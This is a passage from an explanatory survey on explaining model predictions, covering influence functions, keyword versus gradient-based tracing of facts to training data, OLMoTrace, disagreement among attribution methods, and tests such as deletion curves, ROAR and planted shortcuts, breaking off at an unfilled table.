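All ten copies are equally similar to the new review. Removing any one of them barely changes w, because nine remain, but removing all ten lowers it by 0.909, a hundred times as much. The copies therefore explain the score only as a group. A similarity search would identify all ten as the explanation, but removing one example at a time would make each copy seem unimportant.

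### Estimating influence without retraining

Retraining a large model once for every training example would take far too long, so influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. They come from 1970s statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) sets out the derivation. In the version below, θ stands for the model's parameters, θ* for their values after training, and L(zᵢ, θ) for the loss on training example zᵢ.

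1. Instead of removing an example z outright, reduce its weight by ε. Training then minimises Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) − ε L(z, θ). An ε of 0 is the original training, and an ε of 1 removes z completely.
2. At a minimum the slope is zero, so Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ, θ) − ε∇L(z, θ) = 0.
3. This must remain true as ε changes. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H(dθ/dε) − ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*). H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss.
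4. Let f be the output to explain. Its change is its own gradient times the change in the parameters. Assuming that the parameters keep moving at the same rate until ε reaches 1, we get

change in f when z is removed ≈ ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The last term is the direction of parameter change that makes the model worse at z. Removing z lets the parameters move in that direction, and H⁻¹ determines how far. If many other examples constrain a parameter, the curvature is high and the parameter hardly moves. The first term converts the movement into a change in the output.

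For the ten reviews, f is w, so its gradient is 1. H is 11, and the gradient of one copy's loss is w − 1 = −1/11. The formula gives an estimated change in f of −1/121, or −0.0083, when one copy is removed, close to the true change of −0.0091. If there were only one copy, the formula would give −0.25, half the true change of −0.5. The formula is a linear approximation around the current model, so it is least accurate for the examples whose removal changes the model most.

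In studies of language models, f is usually the loss on the model's answer. A positive estimate then means the answer would be less likely without the example.

### Why the estimate is fragile in deep networks

The derivation assumes that training reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. Training of a deep network usually stops earlier, so the equation in step 2 doesn't hold. The loss also has directions that are nearly flat or that curve downwards. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, H⁻¹ multiplies the effect of an example by 1,000. Damping, the usual remedy, adds a constant to the curvature. A constant of 0.1 reduces the multiplier to about 10, so the estimate can depend heavily on the choice of constant.

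Juhan Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that, with such remedies, influence functions often agree poorly with retraining. They more closely approximate what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model to fit z less well, while keeping its parameters and its other predictions close to what they are now. This effect of partly unlearning z can differ from the effect of never having seen it, because a model trained without z might have learned the same thing from other examples.

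H is also too large to compute. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021) reports that storing it would take about 12 petabytes for BERT, a small language model by current standards. Practical methods therefore approximate H or leave it out. The crudest leave it out and compare gradients directly, like the gradient measures in the previous section. K-FAC estimates the curvature separately for each layer, and EK-FAC refines that estimate.

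Retraining a model without an example may not show whether that example caused the output. Two training runs on the same data can give different outputs by chance, and the effect of one example may be smaller than that difference.

### Removing neighbours and retraining

Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared similarity with influence by removing groups of examples. They trained BERT to judge whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. For each of 50 test texts, every method chose the most important training examples. The researchers removed these, retrained the model and recorded how far the probability of its original prediction fell:

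| Examples removed | Reviews, 50 removed | Reviews, 500 removed | Sentence pairs, 50 removed | Sentence pairs, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Nearest by distance | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Nearest by cosine | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Highest influence estimate | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Highest gradient dot product | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.45 |

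The similarity and gradient methods ranked the training texts quite differently, but removing the texts each ranked highest had comparable effects. The number removed mattered more than the method. For reviews, removing the 50 nearest had no more effect than removing 50 at random, while removing 500 changed many predictions. One possible explanation is that similar reviews can replace one another, as the ten copies could, but the experiment did not test this.

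Similarity search was also much faster, taking less than a ten-thousandth of a second, while estimating influence through BERT's top five layers took about five minutes per test text. The removal experiment used a faster influence estimate that considers only the last layer, so it doesn't show how well a fuller estimate would have done.

Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, removed much smaller groups, between 1 and 20 nearest neighbours of a test image, from the training data of image classifiers and retrained them. For handwritten digits, at most 1% of predictions changed. For small colour photographs, 21% changed after removing one neighbour and 19% after removing 20. Removing the examples with the highest influence estimates gave similar results.

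Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining images contain enough information to replace the missing ones. That explanation fits the results for the digits. For the photographs, it is hard to believe that one missing image changed a fifth of the predictions. The loss on the test photographs also fell in about 70% of cases, although removing helpful examples should raise it. Chance differences between training runs could explain both results, but the researchers did not retrain after removing random images for comparison.

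Adding similar examples to the training data gives clearer evidence that they can matter. In *LMD3*, Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) chose 1,000 questions from a multiple-choice exam and added as many as three paraphrases of each to a language model's fine-tuning data. Accuracy on those questions rose with the number of paraphrases, and rose further when the data included an exact copy. A measure of how densely the training texts cluster around a question predicted the gain.

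The same measure was less informative about the original training data of another model. Texts with closer neighbours were slightly easier for the model to predict, but the relationship reversed when the researchers estimated density from a random sample of the data. They did not change this data, so they observed only a correlation.

### Passages that state a fact and passages that change the answer

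If a language model writes that Carleton College is in the United States, which training text taught it that? Keyword search is one way to look for candidates. The standard method, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query:

score = Σ rarity(w) × n(k + 1) / (n + k(1 − b + b × length ratio))

The sum runs over the words w in the query, and rarer words have more weight. n is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and the length ratio compares the passage's length with the average. With the common settings k = 1.5 and b = 0.75, one occurrence of a word in a passage of average length multiplies the word's rarity by 1, and ten occurrences multiply it by only 2.2. BM25 uses nothing from the model, so it returns the same passages whichever model wrote the sentence.

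Keyword search is still hard to beat at finding passages that state a fact. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) found that it did better than methods based on gradients or internal representations. They suggest that keyword search may benefit from the names that queries and passages about real facts tend to share. Gradient-based methods may also do worse because a passage produces hardly any gradient if the model has already learned the fact it states.

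*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages in its training data. The paper's gradient method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers. It scales down components that are large for many passages or common to all the queries, such as those produced by the wording of the question. It then gives all gradients the same length and ranks passages by how closely their gradients match the direction of the query's gradient.

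They tested 5,415 facts in two ways. First, they used another language model to check whether any of the ten highest-ranked passages stated the fact. Then they trained the 8-billion-parameter model for one more step on each of the ten passages separately and averaged the resulting changes in the probability of the correct answer.

| Method | A top-ten passage states the fact | Average rise in the answer's probability |
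|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko, a text-similarity model | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding text that stated the fact, but worse at finding text that changed the answer. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar selected.

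Some of the passages TrackStar selected suggest how a model can reach an answer without having learned the fact. For example, the model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different man, a professor in California named Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have guessed the Ethiopian city from the first name. TrackStar's passages stated the fact more often for larger models and for models that had trained for longer, so the gap between passages that influence an answer and passages that state the fact may be smaller in today's models.

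However, the one-step test favours TrackStar. A small training step on a passage changes the loss on the answer by roughly the dot product of their gradients times the step size, and TrackStar ranks passages by a version of the same quantity. The test also measures the effect of training on a passage again, which may be small even if the model learned the fact from that passage early in training.

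### Removing the passages instead

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, ran the missing test, on a much smaller model. They fine-tuned it on 1.56 million examples made from Wikipedia sentences, using a dataset that Akyürek and colleagues had built. They then picked 50 facts that the model had learned from this training. The data contained 11,522 examples labelled as stating one of these facts, so each method chose 11,522 examples to remove. Models retrained on the complete data got 86% of the 50 facts right on average. The table shows how many percentage points they lost:

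| Examples removed | Share of the fact-stating examples removed | Loss on the 50 facts | Loss on other facts of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that state one of the facts | 100% | 9 | 1 |
| BM25's choices | 76% | 15 | 2 |
| EK-FAC's choices | 17% | 30 | 11 |
| EK-FAC's choices, with a different loss | 27% | 44 | 15 |

Removing every labelled statement of the facts did little harm. Removing the examples selected by EK-FAC did over three times as much harm, though they included only 17% of those statements. Each of the first two rows is based on only three retrained models, but the gap is too wide to be explained by the small sample.

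The last column shows part of the reason. EK-FAC also chose examples that teach the model what answers to a type of question usually look like, and removing them hurt its answers to other questions of that type. These examples influence the answer, but they might not help a reader who wants to know where the model learned a particular fact.

The different loss helps with facts that the model already predicts with high probability. The standard loss for a token with probability p is −log p. Yu and colleagues used −log(p/(1 − p)) instead. The two gradients point in the same direction, but the standard one is 1 − p times as large. If a model predicts "Warsaw" with a probability of 0.99, the standard loss gives that token a hundredth of the gradient it would have under the new loss, and less predictable words elsewhere dominate the passage's total gradient. When TRAK, another gradient method,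 used the new loss, the damage from removing the examples it chose rose from 8 points to 40.

Yu and colleagues also taught a model made-up facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents contained each fact. With one document per fact, EK-FAC ranked the right document first for 70% of queries. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, only 45% of its top 50 results contained the fact. TRAK's corresponding figures were 88% and 7%. This looks like the problem of the ten copies, but the model also saw each document 200 times in the first case and four times in the second, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having more documents.

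### Recovery rates by phenomenon

Sindlinger and colleagues first checked that a group of sentences had taught a model something, then tested whether influence functions could find that group. They trained small language models with and without all the sentences that had a certain property, such as containing a reflexive pronoun. They kept only the test items that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong.

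Each item paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked training sentences by their estimated influence on the correct sentence minus their estimated influence on the incorrect one. The subtraction cancels the influence of whatever the two sentences share. The table shows what share of the top ten had the property, for the best of three methods: K-FAC, TrackStar and plain gradient similarity.

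| What the model learned | Example | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which quantifiers can follow "there are" | There are few cars | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Word order in certain questions | Which girls ran? | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, from public-domain text | Paris is in France | 35% | Lower |
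| Facts, from Wikipedia | Paris is in France | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on all four kinds of grammar and TrackStar on facts. Plain gradient similarity was the weakest throughout.

BM25 scored perfectly on reflexives because the two sentences differ only in the pronoun. Subtracting their keyword scores leaves a search for "himself", and a sentence with that word almost always has the property. The same subtraction hurts BM25 on facts. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves a search for "France", whether or not the passage mentions Paris. BM25 did much better on facts when the researchers ranked passages by the correct sentence alone.

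Many of the sentences that counted as misses were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. So when the recovery rate is 26%, the other 74% may still have influenced the model. A high rate also doesn't show that any one retrieved sentence had an effect, because the researchers removed whole groups and trained only one model per setting.

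### Why the verdicts on keyword search conflict

Part of the conflict comes from measuring different things. Chang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both found that BM25, a keyword search method, was better at finding statements of a fact but worse at finding text that affected the answer. Keyword search can therefore look good or bad depending on which of these is measured.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, found BM25 far better than TrackStar at the task where Chang and colleagues had found it worse. They also trained a model for one step on the retrieved passages. On Wikipedia text, training on BM25's top ten passages changed the likelihood of a sentence by 57% on average, compared with 8.9% for TrackStar's and 8.8% for random passages.

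Several differences could account for this:

- Berdoz and colleagues counted any change as influence, so a passage that made the sentence less likely scored as well as one that made it more likely.
- They asked about sentences that the model had written itself, which can repeat phrases from its training data. One contained "centered on the city of Rome", a phrase that also appears in a training passage.
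- Their model was small and had trained on 230 million tokens, compared with 160 billion in the collection Chang and colleagues used.
- They ran TrackStar without its correction for features that all the queries share. Since it hardly beat random passages, this version may simply not have worked on their model.

Their own method, DABGO, trains one copy of the model to make the generated sentence more likely and another to make it less likely, then looks for the training passages whose loss differs most between the two. It scored 78% in the same test. The researchers also removed the passages DABGO chose from a collection of books and retrained the model. The loss on the generated text rose more than when they removed the passages chosen by BM25, TrackStar or Gecko, but they tried this for only four texts.

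The amount of shared wording also varies between studies. In Yu and colleagues' made-up facts, a function's name appears in the question and in every document about that function, and BM25 found all the right documents. When Akyürek and colleagues gave each made-up entity several names, gradient methods became much more competitive. The number of passages to search matters too. Chang and colleagues scored TRAK by averaging 1 divided by the rank of the first passage that stated the fact. Its score was 0.401 when searching a few hundred sentences and 0.001 when searching 19.6 million.

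Yu and colleagues point out that the published benchmarks differ in data, queries and tasks all at once, so nobody can tell which difference changed the conclusions. Keyword search remains a sensible first choice for finding where the training data state a claim, but it doesn't show which of those statements, if any, the model needed to produce its output.

### Showing text that matches the answer

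Some tools skip the question of influence and show users where a model's words occur in its training data. The best-known is OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in April 2025 for its OLMo models. The institute publishes the training data of these models, which run to trillions of tokens. OLMoTrace works in four steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
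2. It keeps the longer and more unusual ones, since a phrase such as "on the other hand" occurs everywhere.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It uses BM25 to rank the documents by how relevant they are to the whole conversation.

An index of the data makes this possible in a few seconds. A user can then open a document to check a claim, or see whether a phrase that seems original is a copy.

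A match proves that the words were in the training data, but the makers, Jiacheng Liu and colleagues, say that users should not assume that the retrieved documents caused the output or treat them as citations that support it. A document can contain the same words and be wrong, or use them in a sentence that means the opposite. If a phrase occurs in thousands of documents, the ten shown are only a sample, and the model might have written the same phrase without any of them.

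The lack of a match also proves little. OLMoTrace searches for identical wording, so it would miss the kind of paraphrase that raised accuracy in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiment. It would also miss the passage about Alemayehu Mariam, unless the answer repeated some of its words.

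## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

Suppose a bank runs two explanation methods on the same refused application. One gives salary as the main reason and the other gives missed payments. Both explanations look reasonable, and the bank can't tell from them alone which one describes the model. It needs to test them against the model itself.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most cared about the highest-scoring features, so they considered two methods to disagree if they put different features at the top, ordered the top features differently or gave them opposite signs. One interviewee had seen a past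 bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers then compared LIME, a version of SHAP that works on any model, and four gradient methods. On a seven-column table of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, meaning that columns near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods agreed more on which five columns mattered most, but some of that agreement was guaranteed, because any two sets of five columns out of seven share at least three.

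The methods agreed less on text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the 11 highest-ranked words in a news sentence had the same position in both rankings. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or single pixels. LIME and SHAP scored the same large regions, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.001 between the rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

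Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Neither kind of reason shows which explanation is true of the model. The paper reports that 86% used arbitrary rules of thumb or had no way to resolve disagreements, but that figure comes from only 14 people. Seven had a personal rule, five had no method and two proposed measuring faithfulness.

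### Different questions, different answers

Some of these conflicts are only apparent. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that methods disagree mainly because they measure different quantities. They generated data from the formula

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

where X₁ averages 0 and X₂ averages 2. Suppose a model has learned this formula exactly, and we want to explain its output for a case with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2:

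| What the method measures | X₁ | X₂ | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a tiny change (gradient) | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Contribution compared with a value of 0 | 1 | 2 | X₂ |
| Contribution compared with the average | 1 | 0 | X₁ |

All three rows are correct. The results on tabular data fit this account. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which also measures sensitivity to small changes, and the gradient multiplied by the input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, which also measures contributions. The sensitivity methods disagreed with the contribution methods.

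Sarpong and Commey recommend some checks before reporting that two explanation methods disagree. Both methods should explain the same output, divide the input into the same units, and use the same baseline and the same way of filling in missing values. Each should also run with enough samples to rule out chance differences. If the methods still disagree after these checks, the conflict is real. Agreement proves less, because two methods with the same assumptions can make the same mistake.

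### What an attribution cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on what anyone can infer from certain attributions. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Complete:** the scores add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over the baseline.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each column, each column gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

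SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Suppose someone tries to use the score for salary to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near this applicant, such as whether its output rises or falls as salary goes up. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes salaries outside the range in question. It also assumes that the model could combine either behaviour inside that range with simple, piecewise-linear behaviour outside it, as reasonably large neural networks can.

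Let specificity be the lowest chance of a correct decision among all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity the lowest chance among all models with the second. Then, for any decision rule that uses only the attribution,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no such rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

Two models that use only salary are enough to show why. The applicant earns £30,000 and the baseline is a salary of £50,000:

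| | Score at £30,000 | Score at £50,000 | Attribution to salary | Score at £31,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.20 | 0.51 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.20 | 0.49 |

Completeness requires both attributions to be 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20, even though a small rise in salary helps the applicant under model A and hurts the applicant under model B.

The theorem concerns what a reader can infer about a model's local behaviour from a complete and linear attribution. It does not cover the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues proved can reliably show whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem more broadly, as proof that no method can combine linearity, completeness and a property like faithfulness. That would make disagreement between methods unavoidable, but the original theorem does not address disagreement.

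The theorem is about the worst case, so an attribution could still be informative about a typical model. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions showed if the output responded to a feature at all, and which way to change the feature to raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but no method did on images. The image result may not apply to heatmaps of whole regions, because the researchers scored single pixels.

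They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out.

### Randomising the model

Hanawa and colleagues' randomisation test for similar examples resembles an earlier one for heatmaps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised them. A method fails either test if its heatmaps stay the same.

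Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient discards negative values on the way back through the network, and its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a trained model. A developer who used such maps to look for a fault in a network would see the same plausible outlines whether or not the fault was there.

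Whether Integrated Gradients passed the test depended on how the researchers compared its maps. In the map for one photograph, the bird remained visible after they had randomised several groups of the network's layers. The rank correlation between the original and new maps stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to zero almost at once when they included them. Integrated Gradients multiplies the averaged gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline, so the object's shape appears in the map regardless of what the network has learned.

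Passing a weight-randomization test is weak evidence that an explanation is true of the model. A method that turned the network's weights into random speckles would pass, because new weights would give new speckles. Failing may not be conclusive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a good map of the trained network and a meaningless map of a random one may both outline it. The paper used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these pictures, highlighting the right object for the trained network and giving a visibly different map for a random one.

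### Deleting the highest-scoring units

A more direct test removes units in order of their scores, highest first, and reruns the model after each step. If the scores are right, the output should fall quickly. The area under the resulting deletion curve summarises the test, and a smaller area is better. A method fails if its curve is no lower than the curve for a random order. The insertion test starts from an empty picture and restores the highest-scoring units first.

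The result depends on what replaces the removed regions. Suppose a photograph shows a dog with a black head and a white body on a lawn, and the model's score for "dog" is 0.9. Painting a region black lowers the score by 0.1 for the head, 0.5 for the body and 0.2 for the lawn. Painting it white lowers the score by 0.6 for the head and 0.1 for each of the other two. One explanation method ranks the head first, then the body, then the lawn. Another ranks the body first, then the head, then the lawn. Removing the top-ranked region lowers the score more for the second method when the paint is black, and more for the first when it is white.

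| Fill | Ranked first | Start | One region gone | Two gone | All gone | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Head | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Black | Body | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| White | Head | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| White | Body | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

The method that ranks the body first does better with black paint, but the one that ranks the head first does better with white paint. Black paint hides the importance of the black head, as the black baseline did for the killer whale.

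### Deletion tests on breast scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much the fill matters. They tested explanations of a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They removed patches in four ways: with a black value far below any in the scans, with a white value far above any, with the darkest value in the same scan, and with attention masking, which stops the transformer from using a patch, so nothing has to replace it.

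The table shows the area under the deletion curve for a random order and three of the methods. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights with gradients across layers, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients.

| Removal | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
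| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout scores best with black, Grad-CAM scores best with white and with the darkest value, and the two tie with attention masking, but these differences are smaller than the margins of error. The comparison with a random order is more informative. All three methods are well ahead of a random order with attention masking, but with black none clearly beats it and HiResCAM scores slightly worse. A hospital that tested only with black might conclude that none of the heatmaps had anything to do with the model.

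Poolpol and colleagues attribute the poor separation to fixed fills in general, which produce images unlike any real scan. Their results with a white fill don't fully support this, since Grad-CAM clearly beats a random order. They prefer attention masking because it removes a patch completely, but it works only on transformers.

Whether the Grad-CAM maps were specific to one class mattered as much as the fill. A Grad-CAM map explains the score for one class, such as "malignant", while a plain attention map is the same for every class. Averaging the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes raised the area with attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475, close to that of a random order. Attention from the last layer scored 0.407, which was worse than the ordinary Grad-CAM maps but better than the averaged ones.

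The study covers one task and one network, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. The low accuracy doesn't invalidate the test, because an explanation can be true of a poor model, but the rankings may differ for a better one.

### Deleting and retraining

As with the grey square over the dog, part of the fall in output after a deletion may come from the alteration itself. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that this effect can be large. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in a standard set of photographs with the average colour. An existing network's accuracy fell from 77% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered the same way reached 64%, so most of the useful information was still there.

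Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), builds on this:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five networks each time.

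Deleting the features that a good explanation method ranks highest should lower accuracy faster than deleting features at random. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did not meet this standard. VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them did much better than random deletion, while ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single heatmap.

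ROAR tests a different model from the one being explained. If two regions contain the same information and the original network uses only one of them, the retrained network can learn to use the other. Accuracy then stays high, and a correct explanation scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once all copies of the information are gone.

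Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a more serious weakness. Blurring a heatmap cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The reason seems to be the shape of the deleted area. A retrained network still reached 71% accuracy when they deleted half of each bird photograph as randomly scattered pixels, but only 28% when they deleted half as one random rectangle. Neither choice used information about the model, but scattered deletion leaves neighbouring pixels that show much the same thing as the deleted ones. A method can therefore do well on ROAR just by producing compact blobs.

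An example adapted from their proof shows that the problem isn't limited to blobs. Suppose column 1 always equals the label, column 2 is a coin toss, and a badly trained model uses only column 2. A true explanation highlights column 2. But deleting column 2 and retraining gives a perfect model that uses column 1, so the true explanation gets the worst possible score. A rule that always highlights column 1, regardless of the model, gets the best score. In Chen and colleagues' terms, ROAR gives high scores to explanations that are true to the data.

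### Planting a shortcut

In the tests so far, nobody knows what the model relies on, so there is no known answer to check the explanation against. Researchers can create one by adding a mark to the training examples of one class, which gives the model a shortcut to learn. After training, they confirm that the model relies on the mark and check whether the explanation reveals this.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They counted a model as relying on the mark if adding it to images from other classes changed more than 85% of the predictions to the marked class. They also trained normal models for comparison, and adding the mark changed less than 10% of those models' predictions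 to that class.

Heatmaps could reveal the tag and the stripes when the tester knew to look for them and ran the heatmaps on images that contained them. They were less effective at revealing the blurred background. They also gave false alarms, highlighting a mark even when the model did not use it.

The results were worse when the tester did not suspect a shortcut. Someone who has never noticed the tag may produce heatmaps only for images without one. On those images, heatmaps from models that relied on the tag looked much like heatmaps from normal models. An image without a tag has no tag to highlight, so this is not necessarily a fault in the heatmap.

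Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge whether a dog classifier was fit for use. Some saw heatmaps, others saw influential training examples, and others saw scores for concepts chosen in advance, such as stripes. When the researchers did not mention possible shortcuts, none of these explanations helped people recognise the faulty models. When the researchers did mention them, only the concept scores helped, and only when the shortcut was a visible mark. Heatmaps succeeded with the horse photographs described earlier, but the source tag was visible in the pictures the researchers explained.

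Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut that people fail to see. They trained 100 models with a planted shortcut and 100 without, then trained another network to tell from a single explanation which kind of model it came from. Guessing would be right half the time. On pictures of simple shapes, the network was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps and 80% to 89% with influential training examples, depending on the shortcut.

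This shows that the explanations contain evidence of the shortcut, but not that anyone could use them to find an unknown one. The network learned from correctly labelled explanations of 140 models, half of which contained the shortcut it had to detect. A hospital with one suspect model has no comparable set of labelled examples.

The same approach works for text, where a shortcut can be a single word. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) plants words that predict the label and checks whether an explanation method ranks them near the top. Some settings that earlier researchers had dismissed as inferior were better at finding the shortcuts than the recommended settings.

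Passing the test shows only that a method can find shortcuts like the planted one. It may still miss subtler ones, such as differences in contrast between X-ray machines.

### Tables with known answers

Researchers can also create tabular data with known correct explanations by generating it from a formula. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) created three tasks with 20 columns, of which only five or six affected the label. These columns had straight-line effects in one task and curved effects in another, and in the third most of them acted in combination. The table shows the average rank correlation between each method's scores and the correct ones. AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, multiplies each column's distance from the average by a gradient, after filtering out patterns that are weak across the training data.

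| Method | Straight-line | Curved | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gradient × input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

LIME was best at identifying the most important columns on the linear task, but it did worst on the other two, where it gave over 60% of its total score to columns that had no effect on the label. This is expected, since LIME fits a linear model.

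AGOP-IxG has the highest correlation with the correct scores throughout, but the way those scores were calculated favours it. On the harder tasks, Katakam multiplied each input value by the gradient of the true formula, which is close to what AGOP-IxG does with the model. Shapley values divide credit for a combined effect differently, so SHAP would be penalised even if it calculated them perfectly. The correct scores also describe the formula behind the data, not the networks themselves. The networks were right on 84% to 92% of cases, so they may have learned something slightly different.

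AGOP-IxG's lead disappeared on real data. Katakam applied ROAR to a table of incomes and a table of credit-card defaults, where the true importance of the columns is unknown. Integrated Gradients came first and AGOP-IxG last on incomes, while LIME came first and AGOP-IxG third on defaults. The five methods scored so closely that their order hardly matters. Katakam points out that ROAR, as used here, tests an average ranking for the whole dataset, while AGOP-IxG explains single cases.

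*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) tested LIME, SHAP and the removal of one column at a time on 32 datasets. It measured how faithful the explanations were, how much they changed after small changes to the input, and how many columns they involved. More accurate models did not consistently have better explanations. The quality of the explanations seemed to depend more on the dataset, including its complexity and how its values were distributed. A bank therefore can't assume that an accurate model comes with reliable explanations, or that a method that did well on someone else's data will do well on the bank's data.

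### What to report with an attribution

People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, so a good test result is more convincing when it comes from someone independent of the model's owner.

In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey propose ten things to report with any attribution. The right-hand column summarizes their example of a credit model explained with TreeSHAP.

| What to report | Example |
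|---|---|
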